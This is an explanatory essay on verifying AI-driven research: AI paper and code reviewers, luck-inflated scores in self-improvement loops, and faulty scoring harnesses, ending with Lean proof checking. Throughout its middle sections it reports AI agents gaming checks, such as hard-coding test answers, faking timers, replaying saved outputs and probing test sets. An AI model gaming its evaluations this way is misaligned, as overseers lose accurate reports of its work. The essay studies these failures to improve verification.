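Nguyen and colleagues gave AI systems conference papers from 2021 and 2022 and counted the comments on each. Some papers were highly cited, highly scored or prize-winning, and others were rejected or poorly scored. In pairs of one strong and one weak paper, the best system made more comments on the weak one 83% of the time (confidence interval 73% to 91%). So AI reviewers can tell strong papers from weak ones to some extent. But the pairs came from opposite ends of the range, and the models' training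 data may have revealed which papers became famous. The best system averaged 16 comments on strong papers and 22 on weak ones, so no comment count is an obvious cut-off for acceptance.

### Anthropic's automated code reviewer

Anthropic already relies on an automated Claude reviewer that checks every proposed change to the company's codebase for bugs and security flaws before the change can merge. The retrospective analysis mentioned earlier found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

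The analysis covered only bugs that had already escaped Anthropic's other checks, so the one-third figure probably understates the share of all bugs that the reviewer catches. Anthropic did not say how many sound changes the reviewer would have delayed.

A bigger difficulty in applying the result to automated research is that the test had Claude checking people's code, since Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers missed in their own work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, so it now mostly reviews code written by Claude. If the writer and reviewer share blind spots, the reviewer will catch fewer than a third of comparable bugs in the new code. Repeating the analysis on incidents caused by Claude's code would show whether the catch rate is lower.

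### Easier checking or false confidence?

Optimists start from the fact that checking work is often easier than producing it. The shadow evaluations fit this, since a model that could not design a convincing experiment could still say what was wrong with the one it had. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a verifier that reliably judges research could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours the ones that score well.

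Developers could use planted errors to train AI reviewers as well as test them, because the right answers are already known. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, better instructions alone raised the detection rate of Claude with tools from 34% to 73% on machine-learning papers, so the model already had much of the ability.

But training has not always worked. The same benchmark included two small open models fine-tuned for reviewing, one on about 79,000 conference reviews. Each caught less than 3% of the planted errors. Their size may explain most of that, but the result shows that learning to write reviews is different from learning to find errors. Newer models aren't automatically better checkers either. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 errors and the older Opus 4.6 caught 59, although a gap that small could be chance.

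Catalini and colleagues accept that some outputs, such as protein structures and mathematical proofs, are easy to verify. They object to using AI as a general substitute for human verification. AI review appears to lower the cost of checking, so a company counts more of its work as verified and deploys more of it. If the checker fails in the same ways as the AI that produced the work, it misses the errors. The result is what they call false confidence, in which the company's records look as good as ever while the quality of its work declines.

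This argument is theoretical, and its strength depends on how correlated the errors are, which Catalini and colleagues assume rather than measure. The planted-error tests support the assumption for omissions, but much less for numerical mistakes, where a program can supply evidence that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Even a checker with a large blind spot is worth 30 cents if it catches most of the other errors. The harm comes from dropping human review because three AI checkers agree, since their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

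All these miss rates also apply only to accidental errors. If the system producing the work were trying to pass the check, the checker would probably miss far more errors.

To measure a blind spot that its AI checkers share, a company needs a checker that doesn't have it. People could examine a random sample of the outputs that every AI checker accepted and count the errors they find. This works only to the extent that people notice errors the models miss, and neither Litvak nor *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested human reviewers on the same planted errors as the models.

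## What goes wrong when an automated loop keeps whatever scores best?

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that lets a coding agent improve the training of a language model with nobody watching. The agent changes the training code, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it undoes the change and tries another. The loop can run nearly 100 experiments in eight hours.

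After Karpathy had spent months tuning a training set-up by hand, an agent working alone for one night found adjustments he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. He advises researchers to take themselves out of the loop wherever an objective measure exists, but he doesn't expect the same gains where results are harder to measure.

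The score replaces the reviewer in such a loop, since it alone decides which changes stay. Even if the evaluation harness computes the score correctly, the loop can go wrong in two ways. First, scores are partly luck, so keeping the highest one favours lucky candidates. Second, the score may differ from what the company wants, so a change can raise the score without improving the work. Both are Goodhart effects, in which a measure stops tracking the goal once someone selects or optimises for it.

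### How luck inflates the winning score

In the running example, an agent's new learning-rate schedule gained 2.2 points on a test of 500 questions. A reviewer would want to know how many schedules the agent had tried. Suppose it tried four, all exactly as good as the old one. Each score would vary by about 2.2 points by chance, so the best of the four would beat the old schedule by about 2.2 points on average, as much as the reported gain. This upward bias in the winning candidate's score is called the winner's curse.

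Real candidates usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how much. Let s be the spread (standard deviation) of the candidates' true quality, and e the spread that measurement noise adds. If the two are independent, the measured scores have a spread σ, where σ² = s² + e². The share of the variance in scores that is real is

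h² = s²/σ²

If quality and noise both follow a bell curve, the best of several candidates scores σκ above their average. The multiplier κ grows with the number of candidates, from 1.03 for 4 to 1.77 for 16. (It has nothing to do with the κ in Hamilton's curves for time horizons.) On average, a fraction h² of any candidate's lead is real, so the winner is truly better than the average candidate by h²σκ. The rest is luck:

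overstatement = (1 − h²)σκ

Suppose the true spread is 2 points and the noise is 2.8 points, which is roughly the chance variation on a test of 300 questions. Then σ is about 3.4 points and h² is about 0.34. With four candidates, the winner leads the average by 3.5 points, of which 1.2 are real and 2.3 are luck. The table also shows results for 16 candidates and for a test four times as long, which halves the noise.

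| Test questions | Candidates | Winner's measured lead | Real lead | Overstatement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 4 | 3.5 points | 1.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 300 | 16 | 6.1 points | 2.1 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,200 | 4 | 2.5 points | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 1,200 | 16 | 4.3 points | 2.9 points | 1.4 points |

Despite the winner's curse, the highest scorer is still the best choice when there is nothing else to go on, and the top scorer of 16 candidates is truly better on average than the top scorer of 4. But it is a mistake to believe the winning score, because it tends to overstate how good the candidate is.

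The two middle rows both require 4,800 answers, one for 16 candidates on 300 questions and the other for 4 candidates on 1,200 questions. The wider search, with 16 candidates, finds a slightly better candidate but overstates its lead five times as much. A company that cares only about the final product might reasonably choose the wider search, but it would need another way to measure its gain.

### How performance can fall while every accepted change shows a gain

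The formula compares the winner with the average candidate. If the average candidate is worse than the current version, the winner may be worse too.

Suppose every change the agent proposes lowers true performance by 2.8 points, and the noise in each comparison is also 2.8 points. A single change then has a 16% chance of scoring better than the current version. The loop keeps only the changes that score better, and their measured gain averages about 1.5 points even though each one lowers true performance.

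If the errors in four proposals are independent, the chance that at least one looks like an improvement is about 50% in each round. With 16 proposals it is 94%, so trying more proposals per round makes the decline faster. After 20 rounds of four proposals, the loop would have kept about ten harmful changes, logged each as a gain, and lost 28 points.

Hu and Tang prove a general version of this result for loops that draw fresh test items each round and whose proposals stay equally harmful. Most real loops, however, reuse the same items. The current version was selected partly because it was lucky on those items, so a new version has to beat an inflated score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It would protect the loop from some harmful changes but might also make it reject real improvements.

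### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured how large these effects are in practice by having language models improve their own instructions. The main study used two small open models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The models sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, sorted bank customers' messages by intent, and solved school maths problems. In each round, a model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new instructions. The loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a selection set, the test items used to choose between candidates. To find the true gain, Hu and Tang also tested instructions on 600 held-out items that the loop never used for this choice.

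The study fixed its hypotheses in advance and ran each set-up eight times. When the selection set had 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the held-out items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. On question sorting, the larger set also produced better instructions, and the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On maths, the larger set made no clear difference, and no version of the loop gained more than about 3 points.

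Most proposed rewrites made the instructions worse. Each starting instruction was one sentence long, and on question sorting the first rewrite usually improved it. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace, depending on the model and task.

The experiments did not clearly show the steady decline that the theory allows. On the bank messages, the reported score of loops with 16 selection items rose by 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy ended 0.6 points below its starting point, which is within the margin of error. An earlier exploratory study had found a larger loss, but it did not recur. The results are therefore evidence that loops can report progress without improving, but only weak evidence that they get worse.

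An obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules:

- a standard significance test
- a rule that discounts each gain according to how harmful proposals had been in a pilot study
- a rule that picks the winner on half of the items and confirms it on the other half

None of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance (keeping anything that scores better) over whole runs. With 16 items, the pilot-based rule finished 2.1 points behind and the confirmation rule 1.6 points behind, though both differences could be chance. Making the rule stricter doesn't add to the information that 16 items provide. The significance test did much worse on question sorting, where it finished 7 to 12 points behind. It accepted only three changes in 16 runs, so it avoided harmful changes but also rejected nearly all the good ones.

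Reported gains were still inflated with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, that started from a competent instruction. In the first four runs on each task, loops with 16 items reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0. GEPA, a published tool for improving instructions, reported a gain of 18.8 points on the bank messages with 16 items, but the true gain was 1.2. All of these experiments concern instructions for fairly small models. Hu and Tang didn't test loops that write code or run experiments, where the amount of noise could be quite different.

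### When the score and the goal come apart

A larger selection set reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted Goodhart effects into four types. They call the winner's curse "regressional". In the "extremal" type, the score tracks the goal for ordinary candidates but stops tracking it at very high scores. In the "causal" type, a third factor drives both the score and the goal, so raising the score directly does nothing for the goal. In the "adversarial" type, an agent with a different aim exploits the score.

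Autoresearch scores each change after five minutes of training, so it favors changes that help a model learn quickly at the start. Some of these might be useless in a run that lasts weeks.

Coding agents can also improve a score by memorising the test. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran a keep-if-better loop on a problem from their own app, which checks people's recitation of the Quran from memory. The agent had to write a program that identifies the verses in an error-prone transcript and splits it by verse. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each made three attempts from the same blank file. The score counts errors, so lower is better, and the blank file scored 2.0.

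Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. Both had arrived at the same general method, and after 13 experiments Codex was only modestly ahead. Claude Code then stopped, while Codex continued and got much of its remaining improvement by writing the answers for particular recordings into its program. Codex's three final programs each contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. Codex broke no rule, and the failure report had printed the correct answers.

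In a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues held out 107 of the 258 recordings, told both agents they had done so, stopped printing the answers, and isolated the runs from one another. No program from either agent then contained memorised verse numbers. Because they made all four changes together, the effect of the held-out set can't be separated from the effects of the other three.

Codex's programs were still slightly better at finding and dividing verses in the held-out recordings, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. Codex's score in the first study had combined a good method with memorised answers, and it was impossible to tell from the score alone how much each contributed. The held-out score had a weakness too, because only two of the held-out recordings contained no recitation, and one Codex program's failure to reject one of them raised its total error from 0.088 to 0.588.

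### Programs fitted to the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem on 30 larger programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined those features in ways the specification required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to be larger for larger programs, and at the 90th percentile of runs it grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size.

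In one run, an agent was building a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can execute. It first wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it worked out the expected outputs of the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search chose by visible score, so it returned the table.

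Deliberate tricks of this kind were rare. More often, an agent built parts that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for each kind of query couldn't use the other parts' results.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it is probably ordinary lack of skill. When they added tests that combine features to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had lacked only the feedback there. On the compiler task, the same change widened the gap by 25 points. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap either. None of the three search strategies they compared, including autoresearch and one that some of the team had developed, was consistently better than the others. Whatever the cause, a company that looked only at the visible tests would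 accept programs that don't work.

### Ninety-seven per cent of the gap

Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, has elements of both problems. It tested ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The study used two small Qwen models, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. A method's score is the share of the performance gap it recovers, from 0 (no better than the weak teacher) to 1 (as good as training on correct answers). Agents recovered 97% of the gap, and two human researchers recovered 23%.

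The two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods. Nine Claude agents worked for five days, for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents never saw the correct answers. They sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score.

Agents could check their scores on the test set as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned it into a selection set. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model from many random starting points, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. This invites the winner's curse, because the highest of many scores tends to be inflated by luck. Agents also found correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.

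On two other tasks, agents found ways to avoid the research question. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On coding problems, one ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

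The 0.97 is thus the best of many scores on items that had guided the search, so it is probably somewhat too high. But with only its settings adjusted, the method behind it also scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still about double the human result. A second method scored 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse. Luck on the original test items can't easily explain a score of 0.94 on a different task.

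Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems, and gained only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. (Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full account describes one that had scored 0.78.) The agents' ideas may still work at that scale, because the researchers tried only one method and suspect that they drew out the larger model's preferences poorly. But the result does show that a method's score on two small models is weak evidence of whether it will help a large one.

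### What a held-out test repairs, and how it wears out

A held-out test can correct the reported gain with relatively few evaluations. Hu and Tang scored only the starting instruction and a late one, on 64 items that the loop had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates. The test removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, and confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

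A held-out test that compares only the first version with the last could save a lot of human review, since a person would otherwise have to read every change the loop accepted. The test can't show which changes helped, but a company that wants only the finished program may not need to know.

Sometimes the held-out items take the most work to produce. SpecBench needed an average of 93 hidden tests per task, plus a working program to prove that the tests could be passed. When data are scarce, holding items out also leaves fewer for the search to learn from. The recitation study held out about 40% of its recordings.

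A held-out set also stops being an independent test once people use it to choose between results. Suppose a company runs 16 loops, scores the 16 results on the same 600 held-out questions and uses the best one. If all 16 are equally good and score around 62%, the noise in each score is about 2 points, and the winner will look about 3.5 points better than it is, on average. Askarbekuly and colleagues did this on a small scale when they picked the program for their app by its held-out score, and they say the score is therefore not an independent final evaluation.

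Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions suppressed the agents' tricks only when the cap was very tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser caps, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks. The safest policy is to replace the held-out set after each decision, but then someone has to keep producing new items.

New test questions don't help if they have the same flaw as the old ones. In the weak-to-strong study, methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also did well on the held-out questions, even though Wen and colleagues had deliberately made those questions different, for instance by drawing some from maths competitions. Both sets had the same flaw, so more questions of the same kind would not have exposed it. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets, but a person still has to judge which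 datasets don't share the flaw.

Someone also has to look at how the method works. Always choosing the most common answer to a maths problem scores well on both sets, and only a reader who knows the study's purpose would object that it has nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing such methods would have. They expect this checking to get harder if developers reward agents only for results, because agents would then have no reason to prefer ideas that people can follow.

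## What if the program that does the scoring is faulty?

In most of the loops described so far, the evaluation harness worked as its designers intended, and the scores were misleading because of luck or a poorly chosen measure. But a harness is also a program and can have bugs. A larger test may not help with a bug, because the same bug can affect every question.

The best-documented examples of faulty scoring programs come from work on GPU kernels. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of chip companies use to train AI models, and a GPU kernel is a small program that makes the chip do one computation, such as multiplying two matrices. A faster kernel that gives the same answers makes training cheaper. A program can check both the answers and the speed, so writing kernels looks like an ideal job for a loop that runs without human review.

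### From building the code to reporting the score

A kernel harness can fail when it builds the agent's code, runs it on some inputs, compares the output with that of a reference program, times the code, or reports its speedup over the reference.

| Step | Possible fault | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build | The agent's code doesn't compile, so the harness runs a standard library instead | The agent gets credit for the library's work |
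| Run | Answers from an earlier run are still in memory | A kernel can return answers it never computed |
| Compare | The test inputs are too alike, or the permitted error is too large or too small | Wrong kernels pass, or correct ones fail |
| Time | The clock stops before the GPU has finished | A slow kernel looks fast |
| Report | The reference is needlessly slow, or a skipped test counts as a pass | The reported result is too good |

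Agents exploit several of these faults in practice. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with the hardware's limits, rejected 589 submissions from agents, or 14.5% of the total. Of these, 259 used less precise arithmetic than the task required. Another 134 replaced the timing functions so that they reported artificially low times, and 100 moved work to a queue that the timer didn't cover. Another 67 saved the right answers during the correctness check and replayed them during the timed run.

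The comparison step is hard to design because correct kernels rarely match the reference exactly. They may add numbers in a different order and round differently, so the harness has to allow some error. KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 kernel tasks, accepts errors of up to 0.01 for some number formats. One of its tasks is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into shares that add up to 1. With 393,216 numbers in a row, the average share is about 0.0000025, so a kernel that returned only zeros could pass. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes two AI-written kernels that skipped the computation and passed because of this allowance. A separate check for cheating also missed them because it looks for calls to library routines, and these kernels made none.

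### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI, the Japanese company behind The AI Scientist, announced The AI CUDA Engineer. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. The system used language models to translate operations written in PyTorch, a standard library for building AI models, into CUDA kernels. It then ran an evolutionary search, in which the models were given earlier kernels and the scoring program's measurements, and proposed new kernels.

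*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sakana AI's system found a kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's own on 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times. The company's publicity claimed much larger speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for common PyTorch operations, including about 57 times for multiplying by a diagonal matrix (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Sakana also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

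Outsiders tested the kernels and couldn't confirm the speed-ups. A Twitter user called main_horse helped identify the cause, a fault in how the evaluation code handled memory. The search had used this fault to avoid the correctness check. Import AI (2025), a newsletter about AI research, compared this to the system marking its own homework.

Sakana had already looked for cheating, but its checks evidently weren't enough. Before the announcement, it had thrown out some results because the kernels reused answers left over from an earlier PyTorch run. Lange and colleagues also describe checking their top kernels on a range of inputs and looking for trivial or exploitative code.

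By 24 February Sakana had conceded in a statement that the exploit had worked "in a number of cases". An amended version of the paper, still dated 20 February, has "a small percentage of cases" instead. Sakana added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It said it had strengthened the harness, promised a revised paper and apologised to its readers for the oversight.

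Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the revision that September as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer version of the system on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with flaws. They had flagged 88 of the 200 tasks, most of them because Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the reference program inefficient, so the lower figure depends partly on an AI model's judgement. It also isn't a direct correction of February's 1.52, which was a median for a different system.

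Two of their examples show that a kernel can give the right answers and still have a meaningless speed-up. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix only requires scaling each row by one number, but KernelBench's reference program didn't use this shortcut. A kernel that did was 51 times faster. February's 57-fold gain on the same operation probably had the same explanation, in which case fixing the memory fault wouldn't have removed it. The other example applied softmax to a single number, which always gives 1. The kernel was hard-coded with this answer and scored as 124 times faster.

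Sakana AI's web page about the project, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, now carries the revised abstract, but other researchers continued to use the original kernels for comparison. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes taking Sakana's fastest kernel for each of 59 tasks, reviewing it for cheating, and moving to the next fastest if it failed. This review was necessary because Sakana's harness had not screened out cheating reliably.

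Outsiders could find the fault because Sakana had published its kernels. Many projects release less than an auditor needs. Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 research systems and found that 83% had released code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

### Kernel benchmarks after Sakana

Later audits found problems in KernelBench that were unrelated to Sakana's system. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five attempts at each task. The best model, GPT-5.5, had an average speed-up of 1.43 times under the standard rules. Under stricter rules this fell to 0.88 times, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

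One of the new rules made the reference program faster by turning on TF32, a mode on modern Nvidia GPUs that speeds up matrix multiplication with little loss of accuracy. KernelBench had left it off, although turning it on takes only one line of code. The other rule added hidden tests with larger, smaller or negative inputs. One GPT-5.5 kernel failed these after scoring a 374-fold speed-up on ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The kernel returned its input unchanged, which passed the original tests because their inputs contained no negative numbers.

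The slow reference inflated the speed-ups more than the cheating did. On tasks that chain several operations, turning on TF32 cut GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88 times, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests cut it from 1.37 to 1.17, and TF32 then reduced it to 0.90. A company that checked only for cheating would have missed most of the overstatement.

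*KernelAudit* (Li, Song et al., 2026) audited six checkers, the programs that decide whether to accept a kernel. It examined 716 kernels for wrong outputs, forbidden library calls and timing that left out some of the work. Depending on the checker, 51.7% to 66.9% of the accepted kernels failed the audit, excluding those the audit could not decide. The checkers also rejected 5.2% to 12.2% of the 172 kernels that passed the audit. Human reviewers largely agreed with the audit on a random sample of 120 kernels.

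These failure rates don't measure how often AI-written kernels are bad in ordinary use, because the collection included kernels built as test cases. A kernel could also fail for breaking the task's rules even if its answers were right.

### Tests written by experts

Faults like these are also common outside kernel research. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and human developers had screened the problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen the problems most likely to be faulty, so the rate for the whole benchmark could be lower. But those 138 made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its problems were flawed.

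OpenAI found faults in about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. The June 2026 version of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems written by specialists, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Anthropic notes that such errors often keep the best models below 100% on a benchmark they have otherwise mastered.

A test that rejects correct solutions lowers the score, and it can also change which programs a research loop selects. The loop keeps whatever passes, so it may select a program that reproduces the answer key's mistake over one that solves the problem. A model could also pass because it has seen the expected answer. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench Verified problems.

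Evaluators who discover cheating still have to decide how to score it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that choice alone changed METR's time-horizon estimate by a factor of about 24.

### Why a long search makes a small flaw serious

Suppose one kernel in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the harness. Someone who tests five kernels probably won't encounter it, but a loop that tests thousands almost certainly will. If each kernel has an independent chance p of exploiting the flaw, the chance that at least one of n kernels does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

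| Kernels tested | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Sakana's archive contained 30,615 kernels. Even if only one kernel in 10,000 exploited a flaw in the scoring program, an archive that size would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one that did.

The loop is also likely to choose the kernel that exploits the flaw, because the hardware limits how fast a correct kernel can run, while one that skips computation can appear far faster. So the kernel the loop returns could be wrong most of the time, even though the harness is right about 99.9% of the kernels it tests. Unlike the winner's curse, this can happen even when the scores contain no noise.

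An evolutionary search can then spread the exploit. In Sakana's revised system, the language models saw up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest. A kernel that fooled the harness would have come last, as apparently the fastest and so the best example to follow.

Reinforcement learning is a search too, and it can find the same kinds of flaw. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI company Poolside, describes a training run whose score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put a fairly small model at the top of the leaderboard. Staff were suspicious because scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped, and they soon found the exploit. A false gain of 2% might have gone unnoticed.

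Some exploits appear without a search. The kernels that skipped softmax came from ordinary sampling, with no pressure to improve a score, and GPT-5.5 produced its ReLU trick within five attempts. A modest audit should catch flaws this common. Rare flaws are more worrying because a developer can test a harness by hand, find nothing wrong and then start a loop that finds them overnight. NIST, the US standards institute, considers the problem especially serious for agents, which can often run code or use the internet during a test.

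### Is Anthropic's correctness check good enough?

Anthropic uses a task much like kernel writing to compare its models. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

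Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and shouldn't be read as a gain in real training. It considers comparisons between models more informative because every model starts from the same code.

Anthropic fixes the goal and the checks in advance, so no one can relax them after seeing a result. But Sakana's search also ran against fixed checks and found a loophole in them. If newer models are better at finding loopholes, that could explain some of the rise from 3 to 52. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests this happened, but the essay doesn't describe the checks, so readers can't rule it out. There is some reason for concern, because METR has reported that models often exploit the scoring on its research-engineering tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* calls one of these tasks, speeding up a script that fine-tunes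 a model, the most hackable.

Planting errors would be a good way to test the checks. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) does this for kernel benchmarks by altering kernels to compute something different and seeing whether the benchmark still accepts them. For training code, Anthropic could plant a version that skips some of the data, one that trains for fewer steps and one that tampers with the clock. It should also run versions known to be correct and count how many the checks wrongly reject.

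Passing such a test is weaker evidence than it seems when the search is long. If the checks catch all 105 planted errors, the checks' true miss rate could still be about 2.8%. Suppose a loop tries 1,000 programs and 10 of them contain an error that makes them look faster than they are. At that miss rate, the chance that at least one gets through is about 25%, and the loop could well select it as the best program. Planted errors also cover only the kinds of cheating that somebody has thought of.

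The winning program therefore needs a second check that the search did not use. Anthropic could train several models with the original code and several with the fast code, using different random seeds, and compare the results on new data. A person should also read the winning program. The ReLU kernel passed KernelBench's tests, but a reader who knows what ReLU does could see almost at once what was wrong with it.

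### What people do instead of reading every result

If a harness is sound, people no longer have to check every result it scores. They instead build the harness, try to fool it, and examine the few results that the company will use. This can save a lot of time, because one audit of the harness covers every result that depends on it.

We can estimate the value of an audit from the costs used earlier. Suppose there's a 5% chance that the harness has a serious hidden fault, and that the company would rely on 100 wrong results, each costing $10,000, before anyone noticed. The expected loss is $50,000. An audit that finds the fault 70% of the time saves $35,000 on average, enough to pay for 175 ordinary reviews at $200 each. If the company would rely on 1,000 wrong results instead of 100, the same audit would save $350,000 on average and needn't cost any more.

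Few research loops seem to have had such an audit. Ding and colleagues found nine systems in which the results of one experiment feed into the next. Only one had a scoring method that outsiders had validated, and it predated language-model agents.

One audit may not be enough, because a new model may exploit a flaw that earlier models never found, and every repair to the harness can introduce a bug. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a kernel-writing loop that automatically rechecks each new best result. The loop's developers also test each kernel with 16 random seeds and rehearse the official evaluation before submitting it, and they audit the agents' commands daily. Even so, their scorer for a time counted some evaluations as correct that had run too few tests.

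A stricter harness may also leave more work undecided. Li and colleagues used their audit to select kernels for 232 tasks, and it approved one for only 62. Of those 62 kernels, 60 were clean, one was unsafe and one had not been reviewed. The six existing checkers supplied kernels for 40% to 90% of the tasks, but 15% to 41% of their selections were unsafe. For the 170 tasks where the audit approved no kernel, a company using it would have to ask a person to look, try again or do without a new kernel. Formal proof might settle some of these cases, but *CompoundingKernel* ruled it out because the most promising tool it found covered only about 16% of its problems.

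## Can a small trusted checker take the reviewer's place?

A formal proof can show that a program works on every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs someone tried. Another program can check the proof one step at a time. If a research claim came with such a proof, a company would need to trust the program that checked the proof rather than the AI system that produced the claim.

In 1967 the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began Automath, a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check them. Its underlying principle, which the logician Henk Barendregt later named the de Bruijn criterion, is that a program small enough for people to trust should be able to check a proof, however complex the method used to find it. The search can involve guesswork, buggy software or thousands of AI agents, as long as it produces a proof object, a complete record of the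 argument that the small program can check.

*50 years of proof assistants* describes a related design from the decade after 1975, Edinburgh LCF. It treated theorems as a special type of data. Only a small part of the program, the kernel, could create data of that type, and only by applying a rule of logic to axioms or existing theorems. Bugs elsewhere in the program could stop it from finding a proof but couldn't produce a false theorem. Edinburgh LCF didn't have to store whole proofs, which saved memory, but without a stored proof an outsider can't use a second checker.

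Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2013, has a small kernel and keeps proof objects. Most recent AI-written formal proofs use it.

### A theorem passes through the kernel

In Lean, a theorem is a type and its proof is a program of that type, as LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains. Checking a proof is therefore much like checking that a program returns data of its declared type.

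Here is a theorem which states that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true:

`theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

The symbol ∧ means "and". The statement comes before the := sign and the proof comes after it. A proof of "A and B" is a pair, with a proof of A first and a proof of B second. The proof of the theorem is a function that takes such a pair, h, and returns its two parts in the opposite order. The kernel checks it in five steps:

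1. A and B are propositions, so A ∧ B → B ∧ A is a meaningful statement.
2. The input h has type A ∧ B.
3. So h.2, its second part, has type B, and h.1 has type A.
4. The pair ⟨h.2, h.1⟩ therefore has type B ∧ A.
5. The whole function has type A ∧ B → B ∧ A. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If an agent wrote ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ by mistake, the pair in step 4 would have type A ∧ B, and the kernel would reject the proof even if a persuasive explanation came with it.

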